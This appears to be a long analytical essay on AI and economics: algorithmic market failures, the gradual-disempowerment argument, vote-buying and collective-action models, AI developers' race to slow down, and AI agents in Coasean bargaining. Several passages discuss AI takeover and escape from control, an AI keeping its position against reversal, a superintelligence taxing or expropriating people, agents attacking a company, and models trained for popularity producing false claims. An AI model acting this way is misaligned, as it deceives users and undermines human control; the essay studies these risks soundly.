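Newspapers sold outrage, landlords fixed rents, drug companies paid for influence and salesmen lied long before anyone had an algorithm. An economist could say that the algorithmic versions are ordinary market failures, in which prices leave out harm to other people, and that AI is incidental. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek (2019) distinguishes new externalities that AI introduces from old market failures that it makes worse. One way to test the objection is to ask what would have been different without the algorithm.

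Much of the anger on Twitter would have remained without the ranking algorithm. In Milli's study, 52 percent of the newest political tweets were angry, and the ranking added 10 percentage points. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

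That result supports the objection less than it seems to, because the experiment changed what some people read while politicians and publishers went on writing for everybody else's ranked feeds. It could not show how the Polish party would have behaved if Facebook had never changed its formula. A change that applied to all users is more informative. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Merrill and Oremus of the Washington Post report that Facebook stopped counting the angry emoji in its ranking in 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. At least part of the harm had come from the weight given to that emoji, which the company could change with no apparent loss of activity.

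For rents, the shared program seems to matter a great deal. The 50 largest management companies run only about 23 percent of American apartments in buildings with five or more units, so a traditional cartel would need very many members. Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination among users of the same program but not between users of different ones. Greed or local custom alone would not easily explain that difference. They also cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). Prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in markets with two competitors, but not where a station had no competitor. Better forecasting alone should have raised prices in both kinds of market.

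Neither case required modern AI, however. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, and RealPage introduced its "AI Revenue Management" product in 2020. The earlier software used statistical estimates of how renters respond to prices. A consultant with the same confidential data could have given similar advice, but more slowly and to fewer clients. Practice Fusion's alerts needed only a rule about which patients should trigger them. Without the software, the opioid company would have sent sales representatives, as drug companies have long done. But a doctor knows whom a sales representative works for, and the representative isn't in the room when the doctor writes the prescription.

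The language models are the hardest case to describe as an old problem in a new form. A shop that wants its copywriter to make up a detail such as a silicone case has to ask for the lie or ignore it, and the copywriter knows it is false and can refuse. In El and Zou's experiment, the instructions asked for the truth but the training rewarded only popularity, and false claims increased in most of the tests. A company could profit from such claims even if no employee had thought of them. Human copywriters who are paid by the sale might also start making more false claims, but the experiment did not include any for comparison.

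## Could self-interest lead people to hand control of their society to AI?

The social media feeds and pricing programs in the previous section each affected a single market. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that self-interest could also lead people to give up control of their economy, culture and governments without anyone planning it. They fear that this loss of control could become permanent and even end in human extinction. They explain convincingly why firms would adopt AI, but it is much less certain that owners and voters would let the process continue that far.

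This could happen on a small scale in the village. Suppose each household lets an AI agent run its pump and attend the monthly water meeting in its place. Each household saves an evening a month, and one household's absence makes no difference to the meeting. After a few years, thirty agents negotiate with no villagers present, and nobody in the village understands the pumping rules well enough to challenge them. Nobody bribed or deceived the villagers, and none of the agents sought power. A household that went back to attending in person would give up its free evening each month and have to argue with 29 well-prepared agents.

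### The argument in seven steps

For a whole society, the strongest form of the worry, which comes mainly from Kulveit and colleagues, goes like this:

1. A firm that lets AI do more of its work and make more of its decisions has lower costs, or reacts faster, than a rival that keeps people in charge.

2. A worker gets more done by using AI, and gains little from spending years on a skill that AI may soon take over.

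3. An investor earns more from firms that can grow by running extra copies of a program than from firms that have to hire and train people.

4. A government that encourages AI can expect more tax revenue and a stronger military than a government that holds it back.

5. Each of these choices takes a little influence away from people in general. An employer who needs fewer workers has less to fear from a strike, and a state that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens' work.

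6. Nobody gains by stopping alone. A cautious firm loses customers to its rivals, and a cautious country falls behind its neighbours.

7. By the time most people object, they have lost much of the income, knowledge and bargaining power they would need to reverse the process.

The first six steps require only that AI be cheaper or better than people at more and more tasks. The AI doesn't have to intend the result or even have goals of its own. The seventh step doesn't strictly require an AI with goals either, because a country whose people no longer know how to run its power grid without AI can't simply switch the AI off. But an AI with the goal of keeping its position could make a reversal much harder. It could also speed up the earlier steps by offering firms and officials good terms.

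OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a lecture that gives its author's own views, describes how people could begin to hand over control. If a company's AI can do almost everything and human involvement only slows it down, managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel."

### Influence that people get from being needed

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate what people might lose. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it to earn a living, and the customer can pay because she also does work that somebody wants. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and about 60 percent of output pays for labour. The economy therefore serves people fairly well even when nobody is trying to make it.

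People also influence society deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think unplanned influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever functioned without it. If AI replaced most human labour, wages would shrink, and people would have less influence as customers and strikers.

People who hand over control to AI might stay rich, for instance through shares or government payments, while making fewer and fewer of society's decisions. This would harm a collective interest only if they would rather have kept control than become richer. Alternatively, they might become unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems put these resources to more profitable use, which would harm their biological interests.

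There is some evidence that people would resist handing control to AI. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, say they strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But people also say they value privacy and then give it up for small conveniences, so such statements don't show how much income they would give up to keep control.

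The first three steps are also less certain than they look, because people value things besides income. Some patients will pay extra for a human nurse, and some founders would rather run their own company than own a more profitable one run by AI. Such preferences would protect some human jobs and decisions, but they would do less to protect work that customers never see, such as managing a warehouse or choosing a supplier.

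So far, reliance on AI also seems shallow. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites surveys in which 88 percent of organisations used AI for at least one business function in 2025, but few used AI agents for any given function. By August 2025, workers were using generative AI for 5.7 percent of their working hours. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, and hours are a rough measure of reliance, since a board could let AI make its most important decision in a few minutes.

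### Owners, voters and governments

The fifth step is the easiest to dispute. When a firm replaces its workers with AI, the profits go to its shareholders, since an AI can't legally own anything. The workers' lost influence may therefore pass to the shareholders. In that case a few people would gain and many would lose, as happened with the landlords and their tenants. Most people would reject that result, but the shareholders would not.

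Kulveit and colleagues accept that power may become concentrated in this way, but they also expect much of it to pass from people to AI systems, which would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. Shareholders who insisted on close supervision would earn less than those who didn't. Shareholders would therefore face the same dilemma as the firms, and might eventually have only formal control of their companies.

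Voters are a more serious obstacle, because people keep their votes when they lose their jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support. Voters could demand that the government tax AI firms, share out the money and reserve important decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms that profit from AI will use some of the money to influence public opinion and the law, and that a state funded by taxes on AI has less reason to listen to its citizens. It is hard to say how strong these pressures would be. Pensioners don't settle the question, because they live in countries that still depend on other people's work.

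Governments have stopped races of this kind before. If a law limits working hours in every factory, no owner loses business to a rival by obeying it. Karpf (2026) likewise writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. This is a good answer to the sixth step within one country.

No government can impose such a law on other countries, but treaties sometimes work instead. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But industry found affordable substitutes, whereas a country that held back on AI might fear for its prosperity and defence.

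### Machines that make more machines

Competition may also determine which AI systems become common. If a system that bends the rules earns slightly more than one that doesn't, firms will buy more copies of it and other developers will imitate it. Over time, the most common systems could be bad for people even though nobody designed them to be. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies a related process in an economic model and identifies a condition under which it does no harm.

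In the model, firms own machines that produce consumer goods and more machines. Each firm decides how much electricity to give a machine, but the machine's software determines how its output is divided between consumer goods and new machines. New machines inherit the software of the machine that made them. Suppose each machine produces 1.5 units per generation, 1 to replace itself and 0.5 for consumers. A copying error then creates a machine that produces 1.1 new machines and only 0.4 units of consumer goods.

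If firms can't tell the two kinds apart, they give both the same amount of electricity, and the number of faulty machines grows by 10 percent each generation. One faulty machine has a thousand descendants after about 73 generations, and a kind that copies itself even faster can then displace them. In the model's only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. No machine has this outcome as a goal, and people could unplug the machines at any time.

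Ely and Szentes find that markets can prevent people from handing control to AI if AI is perfectly transparent, meaning that buyers know exactly what each machine's software will do. The price of machines that copy themselves too much can then be zero, so a firm that owns one has no reason to use electricity to copy it, and these faulty machines die out. If all machines sold for the same price, the faulty ones would spread even though everybody could recognise them.

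In the model, transparency works only if it is perfect, because otherwise some faults are always small enough to spread. Suppose buyers have a slightly inaccurate measure of how many machines each machine makes. They can often spot one that makes 1.1 copies, but hardly ever one that makes 1.001. As the fault gets smaller, buyers' ability to penalise it shrinks faster than the advantage it gives.

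This extreme result depends on the strong assumptions that firms can't edit the software, no government inspects it, and the process can run for as long as it needs. The faults that escape notice are also the slowest to spread. At 1.001 copies per generation, a thousandfold increase takes about 6,900 generations. If a generation lasted a year, people would have plenty of time to notice the shops emptying, though software generations could be much shorter. The model is more useful as a warning that prices alone can't correct a fault that buyers can't see.

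### Why the people who lose may not resist together

AI threatens some people's livelihoods sooner than others'. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) describes how digital artists disagreed in 2022 about whether image generators threatened them. A year later the programs were much better, and many artists had lost income. Park and Tegmark built a model to explain why people who expect to be safe for a few more years don't help those who are already losing work.

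The players are the members of a movement that wants AI to assist people without replacing them. Their opponents want to deploy AI without such limits. The two sides fight a series of contests, such as lawsuits or contract negotiations, and a stronger group is more likely to win each one. The members can stay in separate groups or unite, but any member can veto the union. To unite, each member must give up an amount *c* immediately. Winning the whole conflict gives each member a benefit *b* every year from then on.

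Suppose the opposing side is united and twice as strong as the whole movement. If the movement is united too, it has a 1 in 3 chance of winning. If it splits into two equal halves, each half faces an opponent four times as strong and wins a single contest only one time in five. The opponents now have to get two wins ahead instead of one, but the movement's overall chance still falls to 5 in 21, or about 24 percent. Uniting therefore raises it by 2/21, or about 9.5 percentage points. A selfish member supports the union if

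(2/21) × *b* / *d* > *c*,

where *d* is the yearly rate at which the member discounts future benefits. Someone with a rate of 5 percent values $10,000 a year at $200,000 today. The table shows what four members would decide if victory were really worth $10,000 a year to each of them and uniting cost $5,000.

| Member | Value placed on victory | Expected increase in the chance of winning | Expected gain from uniting | Decision |
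|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and well informed (5% discount rate) | $200,000 | 9.5 points | $19,000 | Unites |
| Short-sighted (25% discount rate) | $40,000 | 9.5 points | $3,800 | Vetoes |
| Patient, but thinks victory is worth only $2,000 a year | $40,000 | 9.5 points | $3,800 | Vetoes |
| Patient, but thinks the opponents are 20 times as strong | $200,000 | 2.3 points | $4,500 | Vetoes |

The short-sighted member knows the facts but cares too little about later years. The pessimist in the last row cares about the future but expects to lose whether or not the movement unites, and so saves the $5,000. The pessimist's veto of the union makes defeat more likely. Someone sure of an easy win has no reason to pay either.

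Even people who build AI can be this pessimistic. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI developer who believes that nobody can now stop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He expects AI to rule people permanently and hopes it will be benevolent, though he told Teslo he would prefer a different outcome.

The veto makes collective action harder in the model than in reality in one way, and easier in another. A real movement doesn't need every member's consent, and a parliament can make people pay for a policy they voted against. But because of the veto, members know the union will fail if they refuse to pay, so they can't leave the cost to others and still share in the victory. The temptation to do that was the main one in the village, and it would make a real movement harder to hold together.

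Park and Tegmark support their model with historical examples and statements by AI executives that could make listeners complacent or hopeless. They acknowledge that the statements don't prove that the executives intend to divide anyone. Examples chosen to fit a theory are also weak evidence for it. If the model is right, though, the opposing side may not need to make divide-and-conquer offers, because the order in which AI learns people's jobs can be enough to divide them.

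### Developers who say they want to slow down

AI developers are the best current test of whether anyone can stop alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. If even companies that say this can't slow down, a warehouse firm that has never thought about the matter is unlikely to.

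Two changes to company rules support the pessimistic view. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework in 2025 that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

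Five months later, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a joint letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A later copy of the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

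Anthropic's decision is consistent with the letter, because both make sense for people in a social dilemma. A player in the public goods game might refuse to contribute alone and still vote for a rule that made everyone contribute.

However, some developers slowed down on their own in 2026. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost."

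The race continued in the meantime. According to *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI itself had all released new models by 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* steps that Anthropic had taken by itself. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It also decided to wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the capabilities of the next one, and moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work.

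The claim that nobody stops alone is therefore literally false. But these pauses lasted only weeks, and they may have served the companies' own interests. OpenAI paused after its AI agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, when it had good reason to fear lawsuits and regulation. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says that no security incident prompted it. But a slower race might suit a company that is ahead, and Karpf had pointed out before the delay that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

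It also matters what kind of dilemma the developers face. The table gives one developer's payoffs in invented units.

| What the rival does | Going slowly | Racing, if a lead is worth little | Racing, if a lead is worth a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Races | 2 | 5 | 5 |

If a lead is worth little, each developer prefers to go slowly as long as the other does. The main obstacle is then a lack of trust, as it was for the buyers in the exclusion experiments. OpenAI's complaint that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards fits this case. If a lead is worth a lot, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so even complete trust wouldn't stop the race.

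Automated research could turn the first case into the second. Rodriguez writes that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. But a rival whose AI could do all its research by itself, with thousands of copies working around the clock, might make several months' progress in that time and speed up further. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to reach now than later.

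Amodei thinks competition can also lead companies to adopt safety practices. He says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that has to stay near the front to set an example also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Both effects may be real, but the recruitment story is Amodei's own account, and companies usually lose less by copying a rival's safety practice than by giving up a lead.

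Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example and has called for legislation, though he still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI.

### If the AI has interests of its own

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in which an AI with its own goals pays people to help it. Unlike the seven steps, this story requires an AI that intends the result. The first part is easy to believe, since AI agents already hire people, and each helper can take the fee knowing that someone else would do the job otherwise. But the story is fiction, and it raises the question of how the AI would treat people once it no longer needed their help.

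Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that self-interest might restrain even an AI that cares nothing for people. He imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI's best option is to buy the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to another AI's territory, so it takes only some of what they have.

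If people can't leave either, the AI owns their future output in effect and has a reason to keep them productive. Suppose it can take everything now, worth 100, and then only 10 a year because people have little left to work with or work for. Or it can tax them at 40 a year for ever. In general, taxing is better for the AI if

*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *S* is the value of taking everything now, *s* is what the AI gets in each later year if it does, *T* is the yearly tax, and *δ* is the value it places today on receiving 1 next year. With these numbers, it prefers to tax people if *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan.

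Even an AI with only one chance to take people's goods might not ruin them, because people could produce just enough to live on, leaving little worth stealing. A patient AI would then do better to pay in advance for zinc that didn't yet exist. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

Thompson's argument is little reassurance to anyone worried about losing control. He calls the AI that taxes people forever a "rational autocrat" and extends the same reasoning to slavery. The best case also assumes that people act together, since Thompson treats humanity as a single player that decides whether to punish the AI. Real people would have to share the burden of punishing it, and the AI could pay some of them well to stay out of it.

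The model also assumes that the AI gets more each year by taxing people than it would after taking everything, so that *T* is greater than *s*. That may be true if the AI needs their labour, but may not be if it mainly wants the land and energy that keep them alive, as in the scenario where AI systems outbid people for both. If the AI could earn 50 a year by covering the farms with data centres and only 40 by taxing the farmers, it would do better to take the farms, however patient it was.

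## What would stop such steering, and can AI help a group to resist it?

An outsider who wants to steer a group into a loss has to see what people do, make promises they believe, tailor her offers and appear rich enough to pay. A defence needs to remove only one of these. Institutions much older than AI protect votes fairly well in this way, but they do much less to protect the village, where selling water is legal and every household gets the same price.

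| Defence | What it takes from the principal | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Sight of individual votes | Citizens can't check how their representatives vote | Purchases and jobs, which leave a record |
| Bribery law | Promises that recipients can rely on | Investigations, and disputes over ordinary donations and lobbying | Payments for legal acts |
| Equal-terms rule | Tailored offers | Nobody gets extra compensation for a larger loss | Schemes that work at one price for all |
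| Disclosure | Hidden payers and purposes | Paperwork and lost privacy | Honest offers that everyone understands |

In the sale of the green space, a secret ballot raises the developer's bill from 3 to about 200. She may get around the secrecy by paying opponents to stay at home, since anyone can see who turns up, or by asking voters for a photograph of their ballot paper. Parliaments usually vote openly so that citizens can hold members to account. Secrecy therefore protects electorates better than it protects the small bodies where pivotal contracts work best.

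Courts won't enforce a contract to bribe an official, but a smart contract can make the promise believable without a court. In Britain and the United States, offering the bribe is a crime even if no money changes hands, so pivotal contracts that never pay out are still illegal when the voters are officials. However, investigators who trace payments would find little, and prosecution can come too late. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* reports that the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa kept making offers to jurors after one of them had reported him. His trial ended without a verdict. Another court later convicted him of jury tampering, and the Supreme Court upheld that conviction in 1966.

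Disclosure helps people who don't know what they are part of, but it can also help a principal whose divide-and-conquer offers work only if recipients can see one another's offers. A rule that disclosed who is paying and why, but not each person's terms, would avoid giving her this help, although she could still publish the terms herself.

### Rules about the act

For an ordinary purchase, regulating what people do is more promising than regulating what others pay them. Suppose a bottling company pays a household 10 for each tank of water, and each tank does damage worth 30 to the aquifer, or 1 to each of the village's thirty households. The seller gains 9, but the village as a whole loses 20. If the village charges the seller a levy of 29 per tank, a household will sell only for more than 30, and at that price the village gains too.

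The levy works whether the buyer is a person or an AI, and whatever the letters contain. It requires a meter on every pump, an estimate of the damage, and a council to set the charge, and the company may try to capture that council. Somebody must also recognise the harmful act. A surveyor and a pump supplier who each do one innocent-looking part of a pipeline project would pay nothing.

### A rival with money of its own

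Suppose a conservation trust hears of the developer's offers before the neighbours vote. Her pivotal contracts and token payments make voting yes better by 1 for each neighbour, whatever the others do. If the trust offers 2 for every no vote, voting no becomes better by 1 in every case, so the sale fails and the trust pays 6. This is twice the 3 that the scheme would have cost the developer, but both sums are small.

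*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies contests in which one side buys votes and the losing side always gets a last chance to respond. For example, a developer might want a council of 101 members to pass a proposal that a trust would spend up to 1,000 to stop. The members don't mind how they vote. If the developer buys only 51 votes, the trust needs to win back just one, so she must pay each of the 51 members 1,000, and it would cost her less in total to buy more votes.

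| Members the developer pays | Members the trust would have to win back | Payment to each member (about) | Developer's total cost (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 1,000 | 51,000 |
| 61 | 11 | 91 | 5,500 |
| 81 | 31 | 32 | 2,600 |
| 101 | 51 | 20 | 2,000 |

Even the developer's cheapest plan costs about twice what the trust would spend. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012), which analyses the same model, explains that the side that moves first makes an offer only if it expects to deter any credible reply. A developer who values the proposal at less than about 2,000 therefore makes no offer, and the trust protects the council without spending anything.

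This depends on the trust finding out in time and having the last word. Competition between payers doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Games Played Through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2003) studies several principals who each pay several recipients according to what those recipients do. It finds that the outcome can be wasteful even when everyone is fully informed, which doesn't happen in the same way in their model with only one principal or one recipient.

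A trust also needs donors, and each donor would rather somebody else gave the money. In the village, the trust would have to outbid the company for every tank, month after month. Households could also overstate how much they had planned to pump, and be paid for water they would have left in the ground anyway.

### What members can promise one another

The members of a group can pay each other instead. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts with a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Before choosing, each can make a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating. The table shows one player's result if both promise 1.5. A promise of 1, the amount in the paper, would leave each player indifferent between cooperating and not cooperating.

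| What the other player does | Cooperating | Defecting | Cooperating, with promises | Defecting, with promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Defects | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting is always better by 1 without the promises, but the promises make cooperating always better by 0.5. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel out, so neither loses anything by agreeing.

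But people can also use binding promises as threats. In another of the paper's examples, the two players gain most in total if the first gives way, which gives him 1 and the second player 2. The first player promises to pay the second 20 if he gives way. The second player then knows that the first won't, because he would lose too much. So the second gives way instead and gets 0, while the first gets 2. Their combined gain falls from 3 to 2.

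Geffner and colleagues limit such threats by capping how much anyone can promise in one round and letting the rounds continue only while everybody agrees. Suppose a joint project would give one player a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 3. The first player promises the other 1 in each of six rounds, so that they would gain 4 and 3. If either tries something else, the other ends the negotiation and both get 0. The paper proves that, apart from some unusual starting points, groups can use this procedure to reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves everyone better off, but not that they will do so.

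*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) describes contracts in which everyone who signs agrees to lose something if they defect, and nobody else receives what they lose. In one example, two suspects agree that whoever confesses will serve six extra years in prison. Confessing could shorten a sentence by at most five years, so neither confesses and neither serves the extra six. If the penalties were paid to other members instead, several members could defect together and pay the penalties to one another.

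The same idea works in the public goods game with four players. A player earns 0.6 more by keeping a token than by contributing it, so a penalty of 0.65 per kept token is enough to make selfish players contribute everything. Each ends with 32 tokens instead of 20, and nobody pays the penalty. But an outsider who paid 0.2 for each kept token would defeat it, so the players should set the penalty well above 0.6 plus any bribe they expect. They must also make it irrevocable, because once somebody has defected, the others gain nothing by enforcing it and might agree to waive it.

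Fligler recommends that the contract take effect only if everyone signs. Players then lose nothing by signing if someone else refuses, and they benefit if everyone signs. But this rule gives every player a veto, which an outsider can buy. Each player gains 12 tokens from the contract, so a selfish player would refuse to sign if the outsider paid slightly more than 12, and the other three would lose 36 tokens in total. The group is therefore safest if it signs before anyone has a reason to interfere.

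### Ten thousand residents, each with an agent

Large groups rarely agree on a contract, because finding the members, negotiating with them and enforcing the result costs more than they have at stake. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if these transaction costs were low enough, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict by a private deal. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, expects AI agents to lower these costs by representing people faithfully.

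Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes how AI agents could help people harmed by others. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines a factory that proposes to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents find each other almost instantly, form a coalition and name a collective price for accepting the pollution.

Suppose the emissions would cost each of 10,000 residents $100 and earn the factory $600,000. The residents would lose $1 million, more than the factory would gain, so no price would suit both sides and the factory should stay as it is. But if organising takes $120 worth of each resident's time, it costs $1.2 million in total, and they are better off putting up with the smoke. If an AI agent can do the work for ten cents per resident, organising costs $1,000. The same fall in costs lets a bottling company write to a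 million households, but it should help the residents more, since the factory could always afford a negotiator.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make a more cautious case, mostly about consumer markets. An AI agent can compare every contract, carry on many negotiations at once and resist some of sellers' tricks. It could also make it practical to run some markets in better ways. For example, a market could match workers to jobs using their full rankings of thousands of alternatives, which few people have the patience to write down.

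Shahidi and colleagues also warn of a social dilemma in which each person has good reasons to use an agent, but everyone can end up worse off as a result. If it takes no effort to send a tailored job application, for example, employers receive far too many and can no longer tell who really wants the job. They say that evidence is needed to determine the overall effect on people's welfare.

A field trial could provide some evidence. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announced one for June 2026 at a temporary village in California, where each visitor would get an agent that could introduce them to others, negotiate community decisions and take part in governance. The organisers expected about 150 people on site at a time. However, visitors who have come to meet each other are easy to bring together, and they have little to fight over during a stay of a few weeks.

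### Hold-outs and free riders

If a deal needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for more. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer form a club. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the figures into one offer at a common price. He argues that owners would gain nothing by overstating their minimum, because doing so risks losing the deal and doesn't increase their share.

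That is true only of owners whose figures don't set the price. Suppose three owners would accept 50, 80 and 100, and the club asks for the lowest price that satisfies all three, 100 each. If the developer would pay up to 450 in total, the third owner can claim to need 150 and get it. The club could prevent this by fixing the price before anyone enters a figure, but then one owner who honestly refuses could block a deal that benefits the group as a whole.

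Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim, and make a coalition that blocks a project compensate the people who lose out as a result. Both measures discourage bluffing, but they also penalise sincere refusals. A villager who values her well at ten times its market price would pay tax on that figure, and a village that turned away the bottling company might owe money to people who had hoped to buy its water. Requiring unanimous consent defeats pivotal contracts, so a group that weakens its members' vetoes to make good deals easier loses some of its protection against bad ones.

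The problem depends on who starts with the right. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must buy their consent, and some may hold out. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, and some may leave others to pay. To collect $600,000, the 10,000 residents would have to pay $60 each. If a resident's agent reports that he doesn't mind the smoke, he saves $60, and the total value that residents report for clean air falls only from $1,000,000 to $999,900. A loyal agent would advise every resident to do this. Making negotiation easier doesn't remove the temptation, and the agents may just reach the bad outcome faster.

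Agents could administer a contract like Fligler's for thousands of people, but it would be very unlikely to take effect if everybody had to sign. Even if each of 10,000 residents had a 99.9 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them would sign is about one in 22,000. If 90 percent were enough, the contract would be far more likely to take effect, but residents could again hope to be among the 10 percent who don't sign.

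For community decisions, Krier proposes that agents vote with equal weight, whatever their owners' wealth. A vote can make everyone pay, which solves the free-rider problem, but it brings back the risk of vote buying. An outsider who can see how each agent voted can pay for votes, so agents would need secret ballots too. The group must also know who its members are, or an outsider might join the residents' coalition under hundreds of invented names. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identities and systems that prove each account belongs to a different human, but these would need very wide adoption to work.

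An AI could also manage a shared resource directly, as one did in the experiment by Koster and colleagues, but the group would then have to trust whoever chose the AI's aim.

### Whose side is the agent on?

Even a perfectly loyal agent can't make its owner richer. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now, so a low price may reflect his poverty more than his indifference to the pollution. Krier leaves existing law and democratic politics to decide who should start with which rights, and suggests vouchers that would give everyone a basic agent.

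He also expects agents to become fairly equal in quality, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anybody else's. But Shahidi and colleagues argue that if agents negotiate better with more computing power, the side that can afford more of it has an advantage, although they expect the benefit of extra power to diminish. The factory also needs to pay for only one very good agent, whereas the residents would have to pool their money.

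Ensuring that an AI agent serves its user's interests may be harder than making it capable. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. Bowling-shoe agents are convenient and often work better on that platform, but they may steer people towards whatever profits its owner. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that users may not notice, because a customer who is pleased with a deal can't see whether the agent had an incentive to promote sponsored products.

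Krier relies on competition, arguing that people who can change agents easily will soon abandon disloyal ones. But they must first notice the disloyalty, and a household would struggle to tell whether advice to sell its water was honest or paid for by the bottling company. Doctors kept using Practice Fusion's free software while an opioid company paid for its alerts. If one provider supplied agents to all thirty households, the bottling company would have to win over only that provider.

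Krier thinks bargaining would still need the state. Courts must enforce the deals, and governments must forbid some harms outright, such as the release of a deadly pathogen, because nobody can sensibly put a price on them. He also concedes that a government with no authority above it can break its promises. He hopes public records and automated audits would discourage this, but they can't force a government to keep its word.

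### Does European law forbid the company's offer?

The first ban in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must aim at or result in "materially distorting" the behaviour of a person or group by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

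This ban almost certainly doesn't cover an honest offer for water. The offer changes a household's decision, and the drained aquifer could well count as significant harm, but the offer doesn't impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. If the company's AI agent falsely told households that the water table was recovering, the ban could apply. If the agent said nothing about the aquifer, it would be harder to tell whether the ban applied, because people can disagree about when leaving something out becomes deception.

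A program that learns to deceive by trial and error isn't necessarily exempt, since the ban covers effects as well as objectives. Under the law's preamble, the harm doesn't have to be intentional. However, a company could argue that the word "purposefully" excludes a manipulative technique that nobody chose.

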